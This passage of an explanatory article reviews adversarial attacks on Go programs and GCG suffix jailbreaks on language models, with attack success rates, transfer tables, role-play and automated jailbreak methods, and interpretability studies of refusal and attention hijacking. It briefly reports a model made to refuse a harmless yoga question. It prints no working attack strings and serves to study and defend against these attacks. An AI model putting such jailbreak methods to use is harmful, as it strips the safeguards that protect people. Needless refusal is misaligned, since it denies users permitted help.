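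The best result is the right measure of worst-case performance, because an attacker can run several searches and keep the most effective suffix. The average is a better guide to how easily an attacker will find one that works.

### Transfer to the commercial models of 2023

Zou and colleagues had no access to the weights of commercial models, so they tested those models with suffixes optimised on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They used 388 requests that they had not used in the search.

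| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and a plain instruction to open by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

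The most striking figures are in the bottom row, where the attacker gets several tries at each request. PaLM 2's rates also favour the attacker, because the team took eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Even so, the other rows show that strings built using small open models could change the behaviour of much larger systems that the attackers had never inspected.

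Claude 2 largely resisted the suffixes, and the Claude 2 jailbreak shown in the paper also needed a hand-written word game before the request. Claude 1 resisted the suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone, but not the one optimised on both Vicuna and Guanaco. Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so partly imitated it. They also thought a filter might be blocking some requests before they reached Claude.

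Joining three suffixes into one long string raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%. GPT-4 often responded to the longer string by asking what the user meant.

### How researchers decide that an attack worked

A jailbreak experiment needs a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, whereas the rules of Go determine who won. The choice of judge can change the measured success rate by tens of percentage points.

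The simplest check looks for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the version that researchers adopted from Zou and colleagues, which counts any reply containing none of the phrases as a success. If the attack produces several replies to a request, only one has to pass. Nonsense can therefore count as a success, and so can a reply that agrees to help but then gives harmless advice. Meade and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for help shoplifting, cheerfully agrees and then explains how to avoid theft.

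In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used both a phrase check and a stricter judge, GPT-4o, to score attacks on two small models. The success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o, and on Llama-3.2-1B it was 68.7% and 39.9%. The phrase check was useless for a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers and rarely uses the listed phrases even when it gives no harmful help.

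A reply can also sound harmful but be useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automatic judges rated jailbreaks as far more successful than human judges did. One reason was that jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help but gives poor answers.

Better judges exist, but their verdicts don't always match. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judging methods with human labels and found substantial differences even between methods that used the same language model. Methods that broke the decision into structured parts matched the human labels most closely.

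Some of the drop from Zou and colleagues' figures to later ones must therefore come from stricter judging. For instance, Liu and colleagues used a classifier trained on human labels to measure their starting rate of 19.5% on Llama-2, while Zou and colleagues did not use one for their original 84%. The two studies used different requests, so judging may not explain the whole gap.

### How universal the suffixes are

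The word "universal" in the original title means both that one suffix works on many requests and that it works on many models. Later work supports the first claim better than the second.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised 1,200 suffixes against Gemma 2, a small Google model, using a single request for each. They then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. A suffix optimised on one request therefore often works on others, though few suffixes work on a large share of them.

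The topic of a request has little to do with whether a suffix works on it. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for every request in their set. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other. This result fits better with the idea that suffixes act on something many requests share, such as the model's general tendency to refuse, than with the idea that they disguise a particular topic.

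Meade and colleagues tested the claim that suffixes transfer between models. They built suffixes on the same groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, then measured how much each suffix increased the share of requests that 13 open models answered harmfully. Averaged over three suffixes from each group, the increase was zero for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, in either direction.

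Developers had trained the resistant models on comparisons between better and worse answers, usually with reinforcement learning, whereas most of the vulnerable models had only learned to imitate examples of good answers. Meade and colleagues made a model of the second kind by training the base version of Llama-2 on the finished chat model's replies. On five sets of ordinary harmful requests, the two models seemed almost equally safe, with the imitation giving harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average and the chat model 0.0%. But GCG broke the imitation within the first few steps of the search, while the chat model was much harder to attack.

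The resistant models may still be vulnerable, because a search that fails may have been too weak, as in Go. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed the loss to focus the search on the least likely tokens of the target opening. With a separate suffix for each request, they jailbroke Llama-2-7B, one of the resistant models, on 99.5% of requests, compared with 66.0% for ordinary GCG in their tests.

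Meade and colleagues made a limited claim. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, saw little transfer to GPT-4, and did not deny that transferable suffixes exist. The journal version, renamed *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable", whereas the earlier version called them not universal.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

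Recent measurements mostly use small open models, because GCG needs access to the model's weights. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised suffixes on five such models for 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. In the table, rows show the model used for the search and columns show the model under attack.

| Built on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
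|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Transfer depends heavily on the target. No suffix from another model worked on Llama-2, and almost none worked on Qwen2.5, but suffixes from every source worked on Mistral at least a third of the time. Ball and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry: suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. If all these models had learned the same hidden pattern, transfer should be more even. A simpler explanation for much of the table is that some models refuse so weakly that many kinds of disturbance will stop them from refusing. Even without a suffix, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 8% of requests in one of Meade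 and colleagues' test sets and 35% in another.

Worst-case success rates are higher still. When Eddoubi and colleagues also counted successes with the same tokens moved to the front of the request, the transfer rate to Vicuna rose from 15–25% to 52–73%.

Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-4o judged that the attack succeeded on only 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of harmful requests for computer code. The researchers had kept the search short to save computing power, so a longer search might succeed more often. Search methods are also still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed methods that beat more than 30 published ones, although these were tested on a safety classifier rather than a chat model's own refusals.

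### Compared with the attacks on Go programs

Unlike the attack on KataGo, GCG needs the victim's weights, so an outsider can use it directly only on an open model. Attacks on closed models with this method depend on transfer, so the dispute over transfer matters in practice as well as in theory.

The two kinds of failure also differ in that KataGo loses games it was trained to win, whereas a jailbroken model often competently answers a request its developers trained it to refuse. The model must use the content of the request to answer it competently, so the suffix cannot have made the request unintelligible to it. Only inspecting the model's internal activations can show whether it still represents the request as harmful.

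Neither the suffix attack nor the attack on KataGo would fool a person. Amateurs can also show that KataGo is wrong by playing the position better, whereas with a suffix, people can only show that the added string should not have changed the model's response.

The attacks differ most in what a person can learn from them. People can learn to carry out the cyclic attack unaided. Anyone can copy a suffix, but reading it does not teach them how to write another or what kind of input the model handles badly.

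Zou and colleagues found one suffix that contained a readable instruction to restate the first sentence and open by agreeing, which is roughly the behaviour the search was designed to produce. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that even unreadable strings may mean something to the model. In the internal representation of GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, such strings lay close to the text they were built to produce and to other text with a similar meaning. If the same holds for modern chat models, a suffix that looks like gibberish to people would be a fairly ordinary instruction to the model. The evidence so far comes only from GPT-2, which had no refusal training.

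### Jailbreaks in plain language

Many jailbreaks use ordinary language and do not depend on patterns that people cannot perceive. In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character who never refuses, or presents the request as part of a story. This could work because characters in novels and scripts often say things their authors never would, so a fictional setting makes a harmful continuation more likely. The examples used in refusal training may include few such settings. The request also places two conflicting demands on the model, to stay in character and to refuse.

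When suffixes failed on GPT-3.5 in the original experiment, one member of Zou and colleagues' team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, keeping the suffix in place. Nearly all of the requests then succeeded.

Wang and Qi compare optimised suffixes with two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks to use against another and revises them after each failure.

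| Method | Type of jailbreak | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Readable | 100% | 10% |
| TAP | Readable | 98% | 4% |
| GCG | Suffix | 99.1% | 66.0% |
| Wang and Qi's method | Suffix | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The comparison is rough because Wang and Qi took the figures for PAIR and TAP from the original papers, which used different criteria for success, and because those methods made far fewer attempts per request on Llama-2 than GCG did. Still, the Vicuna and Llama-2 results need different explanations. Ordinary persuasion jailbreaks Vicuna nearly every time, so a suffix that also works is weak evidence that the model is especially sensitive to strange strings. Llama-2 resisted most of the readable attempts but not the unreadable ones, so it is a better model for studying effects that only a suffix can produce.

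## Why Go programs misjudge cyclic groups

The games show that KataGo and other strong programs overrate large rings of their own stones, but they do not show why. The best-known explanation is from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who proposed that the networks learn a way of counting that works for nearly every group in ordinary play but fails when a group loops back to itself. Nobody has found this procedure inside a network, so the evidence for it is indirect.

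### How the network gathers information

KataGo's network is convolutional. It keeps a set of numbers for every point on the board, and each layer computes a point's new numbers from the old ones at that point and the eight around it. Information about a stone therefore reaches a distant point mostly by moving one step per layer. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a design with two such steps in each block of the network, so the 40-block network that Wang and colleagues attacked would have about 80 steps, enough for information to cross the board several times.

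The one exception is that, in a few blocks, the network also computes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board, then uses them to adjust other channels. This helps with facts about the whole game, such as which side is ahead. It is poorly suited to counting one group's liberties because every point receives the same adjustment, whichever group it belongs to.

### Two ways to count liberties

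A person counts a group's liberties by finding the empty points next to it and counting each of them once. For a group G, the answer is the size of a set:

L(G) = | { empty points next to at least one stone of G } |

This requires some record of which points are already in the set. Wu suggested that a convolutional network would more easily learn a running sum, which keeps no such record. Let a(t) be the number of empty points next to stone t. The number that passes from t to a neighbouring stone s of the same group is

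m(t→s) = a(t) + Σ m(u→t)

where the sum covers t's neighbours u in the group, except s itself. The count at s is a(s) plus the numbers arriving from all its neighbours. For example, if 3 arrives at a stone from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, then 4 passes on to the west. Leaving out s prevents a number from going straight back where it came from. An empty point that touches two stones would enter the sum twice, so Wu's version also subtracts something when a group borders the same point from several sides.

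If the group is a line, or branches like a tree, the numbers stop at the ends and the running sum equals the number of distinct liberties. A ring has no ends, so the numbers keep travelling round it, and the sum counts the same liberties again on every lap because nothing marks them as already counted.

Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a graph and forget to store the points already visited. The code works on graphs that only branch but fails on graphs with loops. Storing the visited points takes extra memory, and in a neural network it would take up channels that could be used for something else. Training will produce a rule that tracks visited points only if it improves the network's predictions often enough.

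### An example with sixteen stones

Sixteen stones can form a ring around the edge of a five-by-five square. Suppose the ring has three liberties, each touching a single stone, and consider a stone that has none of its own. After one lap, a count of 3 has arrived from each direction, for a total of 6. The total is 12 after two laps, and a network with 80 steps has room for five, which would bring it to 30. If the same stones formed an open line with the same three liberties, each liberty would lie on only one side of the stone, and the count would stay at 3 however many steps followed.

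This arithmetic illustrates a hypothesis, and no one has found such a circuit in KataGo. Each layer has its own trained weights, so the network need not repeat one operation 80 times. The example also leaves out that KataGo's inputs already mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network does not have to work out a count of three. The inputs do not mark groups with five liberties, and for a ring with five, the running sum gives 10 after one lap and 20 after two.

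Those inputs are hard to reconcile with the narrowest version of the hypothesis. A ring has one liberty left just before its capture and usually had two or three a few moves earlier, so the inputs must have shown that it was short of liberties. Yet KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often stayed high until one move before the capture. A wrong liberty count cannot be the whole mistake at that stage. The network may also have counted eyes that the ring did not have, or judged the ring safe overall despite the inputs.

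Wu's own account is consistent with this. Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu described a procedure that walks along the group in every direction, counting "eyes and/or liberties". The procedure treats the group as safe if it counts two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have. On a ring, the walk never reaches a dead end, so it can count the same eye twice just as easily as it can count the same liberty twice.

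### What happens when the ring is broken

If the ring causes the error, breaking it should remove the error even when nothing else important changes. In many positions where the adversary had fooled KataGo, Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, which is possible because stones can surround a group without forming a connected ring. KataGo then judged these positions correctly, whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or between it and the inner group.

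Wang and colleagues made matched pairs of boards by changing the colour of one or two stones, or by moving one stone a single point, so that only one board in each pair had a complete ring. In a pair taken from a real game, the edit changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best next moves or any group's safety or liberty count. But many versions of KataGo gave the two boards very different evaluations, and the same happened with a simpler pair that the team built by hand.

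These matched pairs are also evidence against another explanation. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, an article about attacks on Go programs, one reader suggested that the attacks postpone the capture until it is too many moves ahead for the network to notice. Delay does matter against a program that searches, but in each pair the capture is equally far away on both boards, and KataGo misjudges the one with the ring.

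Other observations fit Wu's hypothesis less well. In one of the adversary's games, KataGo misjudged a group that was still one stone short of a ring. If the hypothesis were literally true, the running sum should have stopped at the gap and given the right answer. The network might treat stones that can easily be joined as already connected, as human players often do, but this is a guess.

Earlier in its training, the adversary also beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings. It surrounded them with stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected. So its network has some trouble with large groups in general. The attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because KataGo could usually have saved the group until the last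 move, and a short search was enough to detect the danger.

### Why ordinary training left the error in place

If a rule failed in common positions, the program would lose games and training would correct the rule. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is really in doubt appear in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years, and commentators treat it as news.

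Even on the few rings a network sees, the mistaken rule that rings are always safe often gives the right answer, because many rings are safe, as lightvector points out. Players call an eye false when the stones around it are not properly connected, because the opponent can attack some of them separately and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, which can make the eye real.

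Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble. They appear in almost every game, and a few network layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

Wu had seen the weakness before anyone built the adversary. In tests a couple of years earlier, the independently trained programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had also struggled with cyclic groups. Leela Zero's inputs do not include liberty counts, so KataGo's special inputs cannot be the source of the problem. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness when they trained the adversary, which found it independently.

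Wu was more than 70% confident that the hypothesis was broadly right. Even if the details were wrong, Wu expected the main cause to be the combination of convolutional networks and a shortage of rings in the training data.

### Looking inside the network

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues ran their matched boards through KataGo's network without search and compared the activations of the 256 channels in each layer. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the board with a ring and the board without one, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels also stood out, though less strongly, in a third pair, where the ring was safe whether or not it was complete. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards and the edit did not affect it.

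The team also gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, from before and after its developers added rings to the training data. The two versions differed most in the same channels, and the difference resembled the effect of breaking the ring in the older network. This suggests the extra training changed how the network responds to rings in particular.

The error may begin before layer 26. Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of the network and found that those trained on rings gradually diverged from the rest after about layer 11, and that the difference became clear at layers 21 and 22. They warn that the channels at layer 26 may reflect the error rather than cause it.

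The pattern of activity supports that warning. A liberty count should differ between groups, but these channels changed across the entire board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. That looks more like a revised estimate of who is winning than a liberty count. To test causation, researchers could alter the channels directly and check whether KataGo then judges the ring correctly. Wang and colleagues propose such interventions as future work.

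Researchers have come closer to a causal account of another tactic, the ladder, which is a long diagonal chase. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traces Leela Zero's judgement of ladders to a very small set of the network's components. The article raises but does not answer the question of whether a liberty-counting mechanism could explain the attack with rings. No published study appears to answer it, so the running sum remains a plausible guess about what the network computes.

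### A program without a convolutional network

Every program known to be vulnerable to the attack used, or probably used, a convolutional network. If the cause was the way these networks pass information between neighbouring points, a network that works differently might be immune. Wu was unsure what testing one would show.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. It divides the board into patches of two by two points. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch use information directly from every other patch, so information about a liberty on the far side of a ring does not have to pass through the stones in between. The team kept KataGo's search and general training method, but started from random weights and trained the new program only on games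 it played against itself, so it could not have copied the error from a convolutional program.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed more search to reach the same strength. The longer version of the paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), rates the transformer at 3,974 with 65,536 visits, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The transformer rose to ninth place on the KGS server, where bots hold most of the top places. It also won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the team's page of game records, attributes the loss to a complicated opening that has troubled other Go programs.

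The adversary trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without further training. It had also occasionally beaten Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

In one recorded game, the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, which should have made the ring safe. The adversary moved back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

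To check whether this attack relied on a quirk of transformers, the team trained a small convolutional network by the same method. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network easily. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary during training, even though their general play improved. Each time the team switched to a larger transformer with random initial weights, vulnerability fell, then quickly rose again as the new network learned from its predecessor's games. The networks therefore seem to learn the error during training, rather than start with it and need more training to lose it. At equal strength, the transformer was perhaps slightly harder to exploit than the convolutional network.

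Adding a few layers to the transformer would probably not stop it from misjudging cyclic groups. If its 16 layers were too few to analyse a ring that winds across a large board, it should do better on small boards. But the adversary still beat it on a 13-by-13 board, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the team built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

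The experiment shows that the weakness does not require a convolutional network. Wu could still be right about KataGo, because two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer might also learn something like the running sum. Attention gives it direct access to every point, but it must still work out which stones are connected. It could do this by following links from patch to patch without recording which patches it has already visited.

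### A network trained on human games

A different experiment suggests that the type of network still makes some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had attention in three of its blocks. The team took 24 openings from games between the original adversary and KataGo, each with a ring already on the board, and had both networks play them out against the adversary 30 times each. They also measured how well the networks predicted who would own each point at the end of those games and whether a ladder would succeed.

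| Network | Games lost to the adversary | Error in predicted ownership | Ladders judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 70.44% | 2.58 | 59.15% |
| With three attention blocks | 23.91% | 1.07 | 80.01% |

Attention helped, and the improvement on ladders suggests that it helped with long-range patterns in general. But Ju and colleagues used only the original adversary, which had learned to beat KataGo. That test would also have made the transformer built by Tseng and colleagues look fairly safe, since it lost only 2.5% of its games before the adversary trained against it. An adversary trained against the mixed network might well win much more than 23.91% of its games.

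### Which causes remain

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared weakness must come from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never test how it judges groups.

Self-play is probably not necessary for the error. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, without self-play, and it still lost most of its games from positions with rings. Some of those losses may reflect weak play, since the network was much smaller than KataGo's, but its ownership predictions also assigned doomed rings to the wrong player, which is stronger evidence. Large rings hardly ever appear in human games or self-play games, so scarce data is the simplest explanation for both cases.

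Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Human beginners have seen few or no large rings, yet they can count the liberties of one correctly because they learned a rule that applies to any shape. A network has to infer its rule from examples, and counting with a set and counting with a running sum both fit nearly all of them. Something about how networks learn must lead them to the rule that fails, perhaps a preference for whatever takes less computation. Deep learning in general could be responsible in this sense, and changing the type of network might alter that preference without removing it.

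KataGo's developers added rings to its training only after the network had learned to misjudge them, so the results cannot cleanly separate these causes. A better test would train several programs from scratch by the same method and vary only how often large rings appear in their games.

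## What an adversarial suffix changes inside a language model

Nobody has yet tested the suspected cause of KataGo's error by altering the network's channels, but researchers have run such experiments on language models. They can delete one signal inside a model, or copy it from one run into another, and see whether the model still refuses.

### Activations, attention and the start of a reply

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in its input, and each layer updates these lists. Attention, which let the Go transformer connect distant parts of the board, lets a language model update each token's list using information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head weights the earlier tokens differently.

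Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The model computes the first token of its reply from its activations at the last of these tokens. A suffix can therefore change that first token only by changing those activations.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared how 13 open chat models process harmful and harmless requests. The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, the team took 128 requests of each kind and averaged the activations at the template tokens:

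r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

A list of n numbers marks a point in a space of n dimensions, so r is a direction in that space. The team calculated r at every layer and template token, then kept the version that gave the best control over refusal on a separate set of requests. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, the strength of this refusal direction in any activations x is r̂ · x. To erase it, the team subtracted exactly that much of it:

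x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, if there were only two activations and r̂ were (1, 0), then x = (3, 4) would have a strength of 3 and would become (0, 4). The second number would stay the same because it is unrelated to refusal.

When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction r at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing r hardly affected general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9%.

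The direction may not account for every refusal. After the change, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests in one test set of harmful requests, but only 22.6% when its default safety instructions came before each request. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction could represent something like harm or danger.

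### How suffixes weaken the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues then tested one adversarial suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one.

One suffix on one small model is weak evidence, but Ball and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger set of suffixes for Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 13B. For each pair of request and suffix, they measured the "push", the strength of the refusal direction without the suffix minus its strength with it. They excluded pairs in which the suffix was built for that request, which left 990,000 pairs per model.

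On all four models, a suffix with a larger push was more likely to succeed. According to the statistical model, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama-2. Even the smaller effect would raise a 10% chance of success to about 29%. Changes in directions unrelated to refusal mattered much less once the analysis included the push. They made success more likely on two models and less likely on the other two.

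The push only partly explains whether a suffix succeeds. On Vicuna, the strongest predictor of success was how much the request activated the refusal direction before any suffix was added. All the measures together accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2, where suffixes rarely carried over from one request to another.

Ball and colleagues intervened in two ways, and both had small effects. When they reworded requests, versions with a stronger refusal signal were slightly harder to jailbreak, with a correlation of −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen. They also changed the suffix search to favour a larger push. This raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and success fell below 1.4% when the push was weighted too heavily. A large push may therefore be partly a by-product of whatever else makes a suffix work.

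### How suffixes take over attention

The refusal signal at the template tokens depends on information from the request, which can reach those tokens only through attention. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. These heads normally attend mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

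Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether this shift causes the jailbreak. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked the template tokens, but jailbreaks failed only occasionally when they blocked other tokens.

Most suffixes must be doing more than making the model open its reply by agreeing. When the team wrote an agreeing opening into the reply themselves and repeated the test, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

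They also paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. Most of the failed attacks succeeded when they copied in the information that attention had carried to the template tokens in the successful run. This transfer of information is therefore almost always necessary for the jailbreak and usually sufficient.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the information reaching the last template token came from each part of the prompt. Let Y be everything that attention adds to that token in a given layer, and Y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The group's dominance is

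dominance(T) = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

The tokens' scores add up to 1, so if a suffix scores 0.9, the rest of the prompt contributes only 0.1. On 30 harmful requests, the optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random characters, irrelevant facts, style instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after about the seventh layer and then almost disappeared.

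Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. Among 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests a suffix worked on (1 would mean identical rankings), which leaves many exceptions. The relationship held even among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance is not simply a consequence of success. The relationship was absent in the first and last layers.

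The team then weakened the suspected mechanism directly, reducing the strength of the top 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens by 90%. The success rate of a set of attack prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on two general tests fell by no more than 2.2 percentage points. This is better evidence for the mechanism than for the change as a defence, because the suffixes came from searches against the unmodified models.

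### Whether the model still registers harm

To find out whether a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful, researchers need to measure harm and refusal separately.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal are strongest at different tokens. When a model wrongly accepted a plainly worded harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for harmful requests it had refused. At the last of the chat-template tokens that follow the request, they resembled those for requests it had accepted. The harmfulness signal therefore appears by the end of the request, while the decision to refuse seems to form at the template tokens. Consistent with this, deleting the template tokens made models refuse much less often.

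The team then calculated a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request. In Llama-2, its similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so to tell the two apart, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No".

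For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader commenting on the team's post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may do something shallower, such as making refusal words more likely.

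The objection weakens the cake test, because a direction that favours the word "No" would keep the answer at "No" regardless of what the model represented about harm. The test on harmful requests is more informative. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in their slides that the model answered "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, and that adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

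In jailbreaks, the refusal signal was generally weak, but in some of them the harm signal stayed strong. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Retraining models to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal almost unchanged.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to separate the harm and refusal signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can describe what many of the dictionary's features represent. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the team looked for features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated the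 features shared by all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

Suppressing the harm features cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models. Suppressing random sets of a hundred times as many features cut it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The harm features therefore help activate the refusal features. However, the team labeled features as harm or refusal by how widely each one applied, which is an indirect way to identify a concept.

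Yeo and colleagues could not repeat this analysis on standard adversarial suffixes because GCG was ineffective on both models. Instead, they used readable suffixes that presented the request as fictional or satirical. Ben-Tov and colleagues found working suffixes for both models, but those built on a single request worked on average on only 11% of requests on Gemma and 2% on Llama. The two teams' results may therefore differ less than they seem to.

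*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three other kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. The table combines its results with those of Yeo and colleagues, who compared plainly harmful requests that the models refused with successful jailbreaks that made those requests look harmless.

| Jailbreak | Model | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play character | Llama 3.1 8B | Active | Suppressed | Chua and colleagues |
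| Request reworded by another model | Llama 3.1 8B | Suppressed | Active | Chua and colleagues |
| Request disguised as code | Llama 3.1 8B | Suppressed | Suppressed | Chua and colleagues |
| Request made to look harmless | Llama 3.1 8B | Down 10% | Down 40% | Yeo and colleagues |
| Request made to look harmless | Gemma 2 2B | Down 49% | Down 73% | Yeo and colleagues |

Jailbreaks evidently work through more than one mechanism. It is unclear why the model complied with the reworded requests even though its refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues took these measurements at layer 27, where the directions for harm and refusal are nearly unrelated. At layer 12 the two directions almost coincide, so the choice of layer affects how separate they appear.

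Chua and colleagues also measured the signals during the first 32 tokens of the reply. For role-play and reworded requests, both signals became strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer. For requests disguised as code, they recovered only moderately. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they defined the harm signal by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and it might only track the subject of the text.

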